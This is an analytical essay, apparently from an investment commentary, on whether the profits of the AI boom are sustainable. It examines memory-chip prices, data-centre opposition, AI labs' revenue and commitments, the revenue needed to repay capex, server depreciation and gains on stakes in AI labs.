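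Profits from memory chips may be more vulnerable. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory close by, and demand exceeds what factories can make. 金融界 reports that the Export-Import Bank of Korea expected the world memory market to quadruple to $886.5 billion in 2026, and memory's share of all chip sales to rise from 30% to 55%. On those figures, memory would account for more than three quarters of the growth in the world's chip sales this year. New factories take several years to build, so memory makers can't quadruple their output in a year, and most of the increase must come from higher prices.

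Profits that come from higher prices are unusually fragile. The next table shows a hypothetical memory-chip maker that sells 100 chips a year at a constant cost.

| | Price per chip | Revenue | Cost | Profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | 1 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| During the shortage | 3 | 300 | 80 | 220 | 73% |
| After the price falls by a third | 2 | 200 | 80 | 120 | 60% |

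When the price triples, profit rises elevenfold, though the company builds no new factory and sells no more chips. When the price then falls by a third, profit drops by 45%, even though the company sells just as many chips and its profit margin is still three times what it was before the shortage.

Higher memory prices also inflate the spending figures. UBS expected global AI investment to rise from almost $1 trillion in 2026 to about $1.4 trillion in 2027, mainly because of the cost of memory, and put memory spending at $367 billion in 2026 and $923 billion in 2027. These figures come from an article in 金融界 that the site labels as AI-generated, and they are hard to reconcile. Memory spending rises by $556 billion while the total rises by only about $400 billion, so spending on everything else would have to fall by about a quarter. The memory figures may well include products outside AI.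 But if UBS is even roughly right about the cause, much of the increase in 2027 will pay for more expensive memory rather than more computing, and a fall in memory prices would lower both total spending and the sellers' margins.

The hyperscalers would gain from cheaper memory, but only slowly, through lower depreciation, while the memory makers' profits would fall at once.

Many of the largest memory makers are outside the US, so the S&P 500 is less exposed than some other markets. EconoTimes reports that Goldman expects company profits in Asia outside Japan to grow by 74% in 2026 and 26% in 2027. That is a much steeper slowdown than in America, and South Korean memory companies probably account for a good part of it.

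Goldman's chip analysts expect supply to stay tight until the end of 2027, though they think margins will widen more slowly next year. The expected shortage is the best argument for the forecasts, because sellers rarely cut prices when chips are scarce. The argument is weaker for 2028, because the machines now arriving in Taiwan and South Korea, which Briggs counts as a good sign for capex, will also produce more chips.

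Rival chips could lower margins even without a surplus. AMD competes directly with Nvidia, and Broadcom helps large buyers design their own chips. In early December, 东方财富网 reported in a headline that the Chinese technology companies Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were shifting money budgeted for Nvidia to Chinese chips. If a customer switches from Nvidia to Broadcom, most of the profit stays in the S&P 500. If it gets a discount from Nvidia by threatening to switch, the profit moves from Nvidia to the customer. If it buys Chinese chips, S&P 500 companies lose the sale.

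In September Snider estimated that index profits could be about 10% lower in an adverse case for chip prices. If that happened in 2028, EPS would be $414 instead of $460, almost the same as in 2027. AI infrastructure companies would supply about 30% of index profits by then, so the shortfall would be equivalent to their earning a third less than expected. That would be a serious loss for their shareholders, but it is not an extreme assumption for an industry in which prices have risen so fast. The December note acknowledges that the damage could be greater if AI spending fell sharply or chip margins returned to their historical average.

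### Voters, permits and lenders

Hyperscalers can only buy chips for data centres that have been built and have electricity. On 3 November 2026, American voters backed candidates and ballot measures that aimed to curb data-centre construction, and Democrats won both houses of Congress. AI shares fell heavily that Thursday. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, reports that investors worried most about Texas, Georgia and Ohio. Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, said that building in the US was "going to be harder" and that every hyperscaler was considering sites abroad.

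The estimates of the damage differ a good deal:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Dan Ives, a technology analyst at Yorkville Ives | At least 10% of the 800–1,000 AI data centres planned in the US cancelled, and up to 20% facing much longer delays |
| UBS | About 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected to open in 2028 at risk |
| Goldman | Limited risk to AI investment |

Ives counts buildings, UBS counts capacity in a single year, and Goldman forecasts total spending, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The UBS figure, from Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), looks the most alarming, but capacity "at risk" may still open, either on time or late.

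Even so, it concerns 2028, the year investors were already unsure about, and a loss of that size would matter. In Briggs's August estimate, the US accounted for 58% of global AI investment. If global spending would otherwise rise from $1.8 trillion in 2027 to $2.0 trillion in 2028, losing 30% of the American part would reduce the 2028 total to about $1.65 trillion, turning an 11% rise into an 8% fall. If half of the lost projects moved abroad, spending would be roughly flat. Chipmakers can still sell to projects that move abroad, so they are better protected against local opposition than American builders and power companies are.

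Ives, who is usually optimistic, now expects growth in the technology industry's capex to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. He still expects the total to pass $1 trillion that year. His view is now in line with Goldman's forecast that the largest rise will come in the first half of 2027, though newspapers treated the change as a retreat. The change matters mainly because it shows how optimistic earlier expectations were. Anyone who had counted on growth accelerating until 2029 was expecting far higher profits than the consensus.

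Lenders could limit AI spending more tightly than voters could. By the end of the second-quarter earnings season, analysts had raised their 2027 forecast for hyperscaler capex from $929 billion to more than $1 trillion, according to Longport's *US Stocks' Earnings Growth 'Beats Expectations' This Season*. They also expected capex to exceed the companies' operating cash flow in each year from 2026 to 2028. Goldman Sachs had argued earlier that supply bottlenecks or investors' appetite would probably limit capex before cash flow did. But once capex exceeds cash flow, the hyperscalers need investors' money to keep building at that pace, and the Federal Reserve's rate rises had made that money more expensive.

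Some large technology companies were already showing small signs of restraint. MarketWatch reported that Alphabet and Amazon spent slightly less than expected on data centres in the third quarter, and Reuters reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some projects that smaller companies were building for it. One quarter slightly below forecast is weak evidence of a change in trend, particularly because shortages of chips and power can delay spending that a company still intends to make.

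### What a cut in spending would do

In September 2025, before most of the boom, Ryan Hammond's team at Goldman modelled an extreme case in which the hyperscalers cut their capex back to its 2022 level. Edwards (2025), in *When AI’s ‘inevitable slowdown’ comes it could tank S&P 500’s valuation multiple*, reports that the suppliers' lost sales would equal 30% of the $1 trillion in sales growth that Goldman expected for S&P 500 companies the following year. Goldman separately estimated that the index's P/E would fall 15–20% if investors' long-term growth expectations returned to their level of early 2023.

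A return to the 2022 level of AI spending would now remove more than three times the sales lost in the 2025 exercise, which were about $300 billion. Briggs's measure of AI investment consists mostly of spending above the 2022 level, so most of the $1.1 trillion forecast for 2026 would disappear. Some of the loss would fall on Asian suppliers outside the S&P 500. Such a retreat has become less likely in one respect, because the hyperscalers have signed contracts and half-built many of the sites.

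The table below shows milder cases, which are more useful. In each case, AI infrastructure companies earn 29% of index profits in 2027, as in the earlier estimate, and profits at all other companies grow 9% in 2028.

| What happens in 2028 | Sellers' profit | S&P 500 profit |
|---|---|---|
| Spending rises 11%, margin stays at 60% | +11% | +10% |
| Spending rises 11%, margin falls to 50% | −7% | +4% |
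| Spending stays flat, margin falls to 50% | −17% | +2% |
| Spending falls 30%, margin stays at 60% | −30% | −2% |
| Spending falls 30%, margin falls to 40% | −53% | −9% |

Index profits shrink only in the last two of the five cases, which supports Snider's view that a collapse is unlikely. But in every case index profit growth is below Goldman's 11% forecast and far below the 17% consensus, and the sellers' profits fall in four cases.

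The fourth case is also less plausible than the fifth. Chip margins are high because customers want more chips than the factories can make. If customers cut their spending by 30%, the shortage would end, and margins would fall along with orders. The assumption of 9% growth elsewhere is optimistic in such a slump, because builders, lenders and power companies have come to rely on the same projects, though the hyperscalers would have more spare cash.

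## Whether AI revenue can cover the spending

The hyperscalers can keep buying chips only while they and their lenders expect the new data centres to earn back their cost. That income must eventually come from the people and businesses that use AI. Their payments pass from one company to the next, and each company reports them as revenue, so adding up the companies' revenues overstates how much users pay.

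### From users to chipmakers

Suppose a law firm pays $100 to an AI lab, which develops AI models. The lab pays $50 to a cloud company, which rents out computing power, and the cloud company pays a chipmaker $30 for chips. Together, the three sellers report $180 in revenue, although the law firm paid only $100. The next table shows the actual payments in the third quarter of 2026.

| Payment | Amount in the quarter |
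|---|---|
| Users and businesses to Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest independent labs | $27 billion |
| Those two labs to their computing suppliers | about $18 billion |
| All customers to the three largest clouds | $110 billion |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet for data centres and other capex | $173 billion |
| All buyers to Nvidia for data-centre products (quarter to October) | about $108 billion |

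*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives the figure for the labs' revenue, and *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) gives the figure for cloud revenue. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports capex of $51.4 billion at Alphabet and $45.2 billion at Microsoft, and Wallstreetcn reports $75.9 billion at Amazon. The capex figure is the sum of these three amounts.

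The $18 billion is an estimate. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter, or 48% of its revenue. The same share of its third-quarter revenue would be about $8 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) reports that close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. Half of its third-quarter costs would be about $10 billion. The labs also rent computers elsewhere, so on these figures they supplied at most a sixth of the three clouds' revenue.

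Cloud companies don't report how much their other customers spend on AI, but their revenue growth allows a generous guess. The three clouds took in $39 billion more than a year earlier, and the labs' payments probably account for about $12 billion of that. If the other $27 billion was all for AI, users were paying about $54 billion a quarter, or $216 billion a year. This is probably too high, because some of the growth came from ordinary computing. However, it leaves out smaller labs, the AI services that cloud customers already bought a year earlier, and any extra advertising that AI brings to Alphabet and Meta.

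The two labs also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the full price of sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some channels, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026). In October OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, a month after telling investors it was $70 billion. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, writes that people took this as an admission of weakness. Axios's explanation that month was that the higher figure had counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. If so, users spend more on OpenAI's models than the company counts as revenue.

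### What the labs earn and what they owe

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It blamed the loss mainly on computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under its long-term contracts. It also booked $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, its profit margin was 15%, down from 19%. Revenue therefore already covers most of Anthropic's costs, including developing new models, but growth has slowed, and price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million.

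Anthropic's spending commitments are much larger than its revenue. It has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150–175 billion of estimated computing payments outside that total. About $70 billion falls due within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is roughly a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace, but Anthropic can cover it with its $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

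The other $825 billion depends on growth. Spread evenly over ten years, it is about $83 billion a year. If Anthropic kept spending 48% of its revenue on computing, it would need about $170 billion in revenue a year, two and a half times the third-quarter rate. That is plausible for a company that grew 47% in a single quarter.

Some of the $895.4 billion is more binding than the rest. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) finds that Anthropic must pay at least $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft over the next seven to ten years, however little computing it uses. But from early 2027, either side can cancel Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX's AI business, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice.

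Anthropic's customers have promised much less in return. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many can cut back or leave with little notice. In June, Anthropic had $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, less than two months' sales at the third-quarter pace.

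Anthropic's computing costs are fixed while its revenue can rise or fall, which has helped the company so far. Computing costs were about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 but 55% of revenue a year later, because sales grew faster than the capacity it had ordered. Fixed costs would hurt the company if sales fell. If second-quarter revenue had been 20% lower and the computing bill the same, computing would have taken 60% of revenue instead of 48%.

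OpenAI is further from covering its costs. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter, but its adjusted operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The $10.9 billion figure excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09.

OpenAI's revenue growth then appeared to stop. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that the company's annualized revenue, usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, was about $50 billion at the end of November. This was the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations. Because sales had risen during the third quarter, a flat $50 billion would still bring in $12.5 billion in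 the fourth, 25% more than in the third. OpenAI expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026 and reportedly has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for nearly three years at that rate. It has also had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round.

Some of the business OpenAI failed to win probably went to competitors. Google's Neon model was gaining market share, and one early tester of GPT-6.2 still preferred an Anthropic model for coding. A stall at one lab is therefore weak evidence that demand for AI has stopped growing, though it does show how quickly a lab's growth can slow when customers can switch freely.

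In the third quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion and spent about $35 billion, excluding stock-based pay and Anthropic's donation charges. Users thus covered roughly three quarters of these costs. The whole shortfall was at OpenAI, which relies on investors to cover it. Cloud companies book a lab's payments as revenue whether the money came from users or investors, including investors that sell the lab its computing.

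Investors expect the labs to grow for years. PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 to justify its earlier valuation of $965 billion. Revenue would have to grow about 50–60% a year for four years from the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. In its November listing, the company sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and by early December the shares were trading 45% above the offer price.

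### What $1 trillion of capex has to earn

A data centre has to repay its cost, with a return, before its equipment wears out or becomes obsolete. The yearly amount can be worked out like the payment on a mortgage. Let $K$ be the capex, $n$ the number of years the assets last, $r$ the yearly return that investors require, and $c$ the share of revenue that goes on electricity, staff and other running costs. The revenue needed each year is

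$$R = \frac{K \times r}{\left(1-(1+r)^{-n}\right)(1-c)}$$

If $1 trillion of capex buys assets that last six years, the owners need about $230 billion a year after running costs to recover the money and earn a 10% return. Six years is a compromise between chips, which may last five years or less, and buildings, which last for decades. If running costs take 40% of revenue, the owners need revenue of about $383 billion a year ($230 billion / 0.6).

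| Assumption | Yearly revenue needed per $1 trillion |
|---|---|
| Six-year life, 10% return, 40% running costs | $383 billion |
| Assets last four years | $526 billion |
| Assets last eight years | $312 billion |
| Running costs take 25% of revenue | $306 billion |
| Running costs take 50% of revenue | $459 billion |
| Investors accept a 6% return | $339 billion |
| Investors require a 15% return | $440 billion |
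| Eight years, 25% and 6% together | $215 billion |
| Four years, 50% and 15% together | $701 billion |

The revenue needed depends most on how long the assets last. Shortening their life from six years to four adds $143 billion, while raising the required return from 10% to 15% adds $57 billion.

These are the amounts that data-centre owners must collect. Users who buy through a lab have to pay more, because the lab also has to pay its researchers and sales staff. A lab that spends 55% of its revenue on computing, as Anthropic did in the first half of the year, would have to collect about $700 billion from users to pay its suppliers $383 billion.

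Even a generous guess of what users now pay, $216 billion, is well short of $383 billion, and worldwide AI investment in 2026 alone is slightly more than $1 trillion. But comparing current revenue with current spending is too harsh, because much of the equipment bought in 2026 isn't running yet and current revenue comes mostly from smaller, earlier investments. A fairer test is how fast revenue must grow.

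### How fast the clouds have to grow

Goldman's forecasts of AI investment for 2026 and 2027 add up to $2.9 trillion. If each trillion requires $383 billion of new yearly revenue, the total requires about $1.1 trillion a year once everything is running, perhaps by late 2028. For comparison, businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter, up 55% from a year earlier, which is a yearly rate of $672 billion. This comparison assumes that all the new revenue has to come through the cloud market and stays at its 2028 level for as long as the equipment lasts.

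| Cloud growth in each of the next two years | New yearly revenue | Result for the owners |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | $1.1 trillion | They earn the required 10% a year |
| 55% | $940 billion | They earn about 5% a year |
| 40% | $645 billion | They recover about 80% of what they spent |
| 30% | $464 billion | They recover a little under 60% |

If the cloud market keeps growing at its present rate for two more years, the owners get their money back with a return close to what US government bonds pay. If growth slows to 40%, still very fast for such a large industry, they lose a fifth of their investment. The calculation understates the return by leaving out what some of the equipment will earn from advertising or from software that doesn't count as cloud revenue. But it also attributes all cloud growth to AI investment, including growth that would have happened anyway, which overstates the return.

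Recent results are the optimists' best evidence that growth can stay high:

| | Revenue in the third quarter | Growth in a year | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | $46.0 billion | 39% | $17.8 billion |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% | not reported separately |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | $11.1 billion |

Amazon (2026) announced that AWS's growth had sped up for six quarters in a row, to its fastest rate in nearly five years. AWS's operating margin rose from about 35% to 39% in a year, and Google Cloud's rose from 24% to 36%. In the six-year example above, owners who earn exactly the required return have a margin of only 16%, so the capacity already in use seems to pay well. Whether the far larger capacity under construction will do the same depends mostly on finding enough customers.

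So far customers have been easy to find. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply", and blamed delays at outside suppliers for capex that fell short of analysts' forecasts. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors AWS would grow by 40% in each of the next two years. That would add about $74 billion to AWS's yearly revenue in the first year. By the six-year calculation, Amazon's planned 2026 capex of $220 billion requires $84 billion in added yearly revenue, and some of that capex is for robots and satellites rather than AWS. If Jassy's forecast is right, Amazon's 2026 spending roughly pays for itself, but the company expects to spend significantly more in 2027.

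Jassy can point to AWS's $578 billion backlog of work that customers have ordered but AWS has not yet delivered. The backlog has more than doubled in a year and equals about three years of AWS revenue at the current rate. But that revenue depends on customers being able to pay. Anthropic's minimum commitment of $110 billion could make up as much as 19% of the total, and Anthropic will need a great deal of new revenue to honour it. Analysts are also more cautious than Jassy and don't expect the big cloud companies' revenue growth to keep accelerating, according to 东方财富网's description of Goldman's December note.

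### What users get for their money

Companies could afford to spend much more on AI. Goldman estimates that S&P 500 companies spend less than 0.5% of their revenue on inference, or running AI models. Their combined sales are very roughly $20 trillion a year, so they spend less than $100 billion. If they spent 2% of sales, the total would be about $400 billion, more than the yearly AI revenue required for $1 trillion of capex in the six-year example.

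Whether companies will spend more on AI depends on what they get in return. At a profit margin of 12%, spending an extra 1.5% of sales on AI would cut pre-tax profit by an eighth if it brought no benefit. Goldman warned that AI bills could squeeze margins unless companies cut other costs or earn more. The low figure of 0.5% is evidence that spending has room to grow, but it doesn't show whether users will find it worthwhile.

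Better models make it more likely that AI revenue will cover the spending. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measured how often the work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Clients may pay more for a finished job than for a chatbot's advice. But the labs won't keep all of the gain, because competition tends to lower prices, which passes part of it on to customers.

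There are signs at AWS that the price per token is falling. Customers of Bedrock, its service for using models from many labs, processed nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier, while spending by Fortune 500 companies rose nearly sevenfold. If those companies' use grew as fast as everyone else's, the price they paid per token fell by about 60%. When prices fall that fast, spending can grow quickly only if use grows much faster.

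In June there was talk of a backlash against the cost of AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and found that 40% had cut costs by less than 10% with AI. But a company that spends 0.5% of its revenue on AI and cuts its costs by even 3% typically saves much more than it spends. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the quarter after the survey, so any cutbacks by customers were too small to reduce its total.

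In October, Alphabet reported that Google Cloud's revenue had doubled, but that its search business had grown by only 12%, down from 17% in the previous quarter. Some investors feared that AI was taking customers from search, and the shares fell almost 13% in a day. If people ask a chatbot instead of searching the web, Alphabet may gain AI revenue but lose advertising revenue, and only the difference helps to pay for its data centres.

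### Cash and debt

Companies have to pay for AI infrastructure before it brings in revenue. Amazon's operations produced $168.3 billion of cash in the year to September, 29% more than in the year before, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). But its spending on property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, two and a half times the increase in its operating cash. Its free cash flow, which is operating cash minus capital spending, went from an inflow of $14.8 billion to an outflow of $42.4 billion.

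Alphabet also used up more cash in the third quarter than in the second. Microsoft did much better, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening gap between Microsoft and competitors that rely more on investors' money. Amazon's negative free cash flow means it can no longer pay for its data centres out of its own income. Such self-funding was one of Oppenheimer's reassurances in 2025. Negative free cash flow isn't in itself a sign of failure, because any company that builds quickly spends before it earns.

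The Bank of England warned in November that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. At a rate of 6%, interest on $300 billion would be $18 billion a year, far less than the $168.3 billion that Amazon's operations alone bring in. The cloud companies could therefore lose a lot of money on AI and still pay their lenders. Their shareholders would bear the losses, as would chipmakers once the cloud companies cut their orders.

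Smaller builders have no such cushion. Investors watch CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, most closely. On 5 November the price of insuring its debt against default, through contracts called credit default swaps, reached a record, Reuters reported, and its shares had lost at least half their value since 6 October. If this insurance costs 6% of the debt each year, and lenders would expect to lose 60% of their money in a default, the price implies about a 10% chance of default each year. That estimate is somewhat too high because sellers also charge for taking the risk.

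In *Market Pulse November*, Ashley, Gambarini and Forrest (2026) attribute the wider strain in AI companies' debt to higher interest rates, which have made investors look harder at how companies fund their capex. The three strategists, from Goldman's asset management arm, thought riskier bonds had fallen far enough to recover somewhat. But CoreWeave's shares dropped another 12% on 4 December, after the report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. Weaker builders may lose access to credit long before anyone knows whether AI revenue can cover the spending. Chipmakers would then lose some orders even if the hyperscalers kept buying.

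## Whether accounting makes profits look larger than they are

A company spreads a server's cost over the years it expects the server to last, so assuming a longer life lowers annual depreciation and raises reported profit at first. Michael Burry, the investor made famous by *The Big Short*, thinks the big technology companies assume far too many years. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) quotes him calling the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". Burry estimates that it will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

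People who distrust AI profits often also complain that technology companies count paper gains on their investments in AI labs as profit, and that suppliers finance their customers' purchases. Each complaint could be true without the others, and the amounts involved are very different.

### How asset lives change profit

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on servers that bring in $30 billion a year, after running costs, for six years. The table shows its yearly profit, in billions of dollars, under three write-off periods.

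| Write-off period | Yearly depreciation | Profit in years 1–3 | Profit in years 4–5 | Profit in year 6 | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 33.3 | −3.3 | 30 | 30 | 80 |
| Five years | 20 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Six years | 16.7 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 80 |

The choice of write-off period moves profit from one year to another but doesn't create any. In the earlier example of buyers and sellers, depreciation caught up with steady spending, as it would with any write-off period. But the choice matters a great deal while spending is growing. If purchases rise by 50% a year, annual depreciation equals 70% of that year's spending with a three-year write-off period, but only 46% with a six-year one. Longer periods therefore shift more of the cost of a boom into the years after it.

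When Burry published his estimate in November 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle wrote off servers over about six years and Meta over five and a half. At the start of 2022, Alphabet and Microsoft had used four. In January 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five because AI was speeding up technical change. That is decent evidence for Burry, since the change lowered Amazon's own profit, but five years is still much longer than three.

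Burry's figure averages about $59 billion a year. He made the estimate before the hyperscalers sharply raised their 2026 spending plans, so the same assumptions would now give a larger number. A rough update could assume that half of hyperscaler capex goes on servers, which would put server spending at about $200 billion in 2025, $400 billion in 2026 and $500 billion in 2027.

| Assumed life | Depreciation on these servers in 2026 | In 2027 | S&P 500 profit in 2027, compared with six-year lives |
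|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | $100 billion | $183 billion | |
| Five years | $120 billion | $220 billion | 0.8% lower |
| Three years | $200 billion | $367 billion | 4% lower |

The figures in the last column are after tax at 23% and are based on index profits of about $3.5 trillion, since each dollar of S&P 500 EPS equals roughly $8.5 billion of company profit. Including servers bought before 2025 would narrow the gap a little. So even if servers lasted half as long as most hyperscalers assume, profits for the index as a whole would be only slightly lower.

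The effect on the hyperscalers is much larger. In the first half of 2026, Amazon charged $38.9 billion of depreciation and amortization and reported operating income of $51.4 billion (Amazon, 2026). Writing assets off over five years instead of six raises the yearly charge by a fifth. Raising Amazon's whole charge by that much would have cut its operating income by 15%. The true effect would be smaller, because the charge also covers warehouses and video content, and Amazon already writes some servers off over five years.

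### Do old chips keep earning?

The industry replies that old chips are still in use. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November that software can keep old hardware productive for longer (Rajgopal, 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*). In August Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief and now its interim chief executive, said the company's computing was "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". Nvidia was also still shipping Hopper chips, a design two generations old.

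Nvidia has an interest in this argument, so market rents are better evidence. Duprey reports that Carmen Li, who runs the price-data firm Silicon Data, said older AI chips were holding their value better than expected and rents for some of them had risen. If chips became worthless after two or three years, nobody would pay more to rent them. Many jobs, including everyday use of finished models, don't need the newest hardware.

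But these rents come from a shortage. Kress expected tight supply to last at least until the end of Nvidia's 2028 fiscal year, in January 2028. Duprey points out that Vera Rubin, Nvidia's new generation of chips, could ease the shortage and weaken demand for older ones. A server bought in 2026 and written off over six years has to keep earning until 2032, so most of its assumed life falls after the period covered by Kress's forecast. Burry's argument is also consistent with old chips keeping some commercial value, because he objects to the number of years over which companies write them off.

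Rajgopal argues that old chips can still work even if the accounting is wrong or the investment is unprofitable. Straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year, can overstate early profits even when the assumed lifespan is correct. Suppose $100 billion of servers last six years as assumed, but their annual earnings, in billions of dollars, are 40, 25, 15, 10, 6 and 4 as newer chips undercut them. The servers earn back exactly what they cost, so the owner makes no profit overall. Straight-line accounts would still show a profit of about $23 billion in the first year and $8 billion in the second, followed by four years of losses. A method that charges more in the early years would fit such servers better.

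Auditors will not necessarily force a company to recognise the loss sooner. Under US rules, Rajgopal explains, a company writes equipment down only if the cash it expects from using and eventually selling it falls below its book value, and the test does not discount later cash. Servers with a book value of $60 billion that should bring in $62 billion, spread evenly over five years, would pass the test, even though that cash is worth only $47 billion today at a required return of 10%. If the expected total then fell by $3 billion, to $59 billion, the servers would fail, and the owner would have to cut their book value to what they are worth, about $45 billion, and record a $15 billion loss all at once. The absence of a write-down in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the data centres will earn an adequate return.

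Depreciation can also understate what a company must keep spending. Rajgopal uses Warren Buffett's measure of "owner earnings", which is profit plus depreciation, minus the capex a business needs to hold its competitive position. Amazon bought $173 billion of property and equipment in the year to June, and its depreciation and amortization were $75 billion. If more than half of hyperscaler capex replaces obsolete hardware, as Research Affiliates argues, Amazon needed to spend at least $87 billion to hold its position, about $11 billion more than it charged. That estimate depends on a contested assumption about how fast rivals' new chips make old capacity uncompetitive. Outsiders can't check it because the companies don't publish the ages of their chips.

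### How a lab's rising value becomes profit

When a company owns part of an AI lab, a rise in the lab's value can increase the company's profit even if the company sells none of its stake. Suppose it pays $5 billion for 10% of a lab. Other investors later buy shares at a price that values the lab at $100 billion, so the stake is worth $10 billion. The company reports a $5 billion gain in non-operating income but receives no cash. If the lab's value then falls, the company reports a loss.

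An investor with significant influence over another firm usually follows a different rule, the equity method, and records its share of that firm's profits and losses. Microsoft has treated its stake in OpenAI this way. Its share of OpenAI's losses reduces its own reported profit, so owning part of an AI lab does not always make a company's profits look larger.

Amazon (2026) reported that its net income of $30.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 included $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic. Its second-quarter net income of $62.6 billion included $53.4 billion of pre-tax other income, mainly from Anthropic. That other income was more than three times AWS's operating profit for the quarter. Alphabet gained $99 billion in the second quarter on stakes in companies including SpaceX and Anthropic, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). Because SpaceX is a rocket and satellite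 business, not all of that gain came from AI labs.

Net income and operating income consequently grew at very different rates:

| | Net income | Change in a year | Change in operating income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first quarter | $30.3 billion | +77% | +30% |
| Amazon, second quarter | $62.6 billion | +245% | +43% |
| Amazon, third quarter | $20.7 billion | −2% | +61% |
| Alphabet, third quarter | $26.5 billion | −24% | +30% |

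In the third quarter, the distortion reversed. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its stakes after gaining $10.7 billion a year earlier (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Amazon had gained $9.5 billion on Anthropic in the same quarter of 2025. Judged by net income, both companies' businesses would have seemed to be booming in the spring and shrinking by the autumn, although operating income grew quickly in both periods.

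None of this is hidden. Amazon mentions the gains in the same list as its profit, and its cash flow statement subtracts $69 billion of non-operating income from first-half net income of $92.9 billion. After tax, those gains supplied more than half of the half-year's profit. (Alphabet's $8.7 billion loss cut its net income by $6.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026), which suggests that about 77 cents of each dollar gained or lost reaches net income.)

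The gains also make reported profits depend on the mood of investors. If investors become less keen on AI labs, the labs' shareholders report losses as the value of their stakes falls, even if customers use as much AI as before. Rising share prices have the opposite effect. Anthropic's shares traded well above their offer price in early December 2026, and if that lasts until the end of the month, Amazon and Alphabet could report another large gain for the fourth quarter.

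### Why Goldman has two growth rates

Goldman's *Global Markets Outlook 2027* puts profit growth at 36% in 2026 and 11% in 2027, according to Times of Oman's *S&P 500 earnings growth projected to slow to 11% in 2027* (2026). Snider's December note puts it at about 30% and 18%. The difference is probably due to gains on stakes in other companies, which Snider's note leaves out, according to 东方财富网. Amazon's and Alphabet's results can be used to test this explanation.

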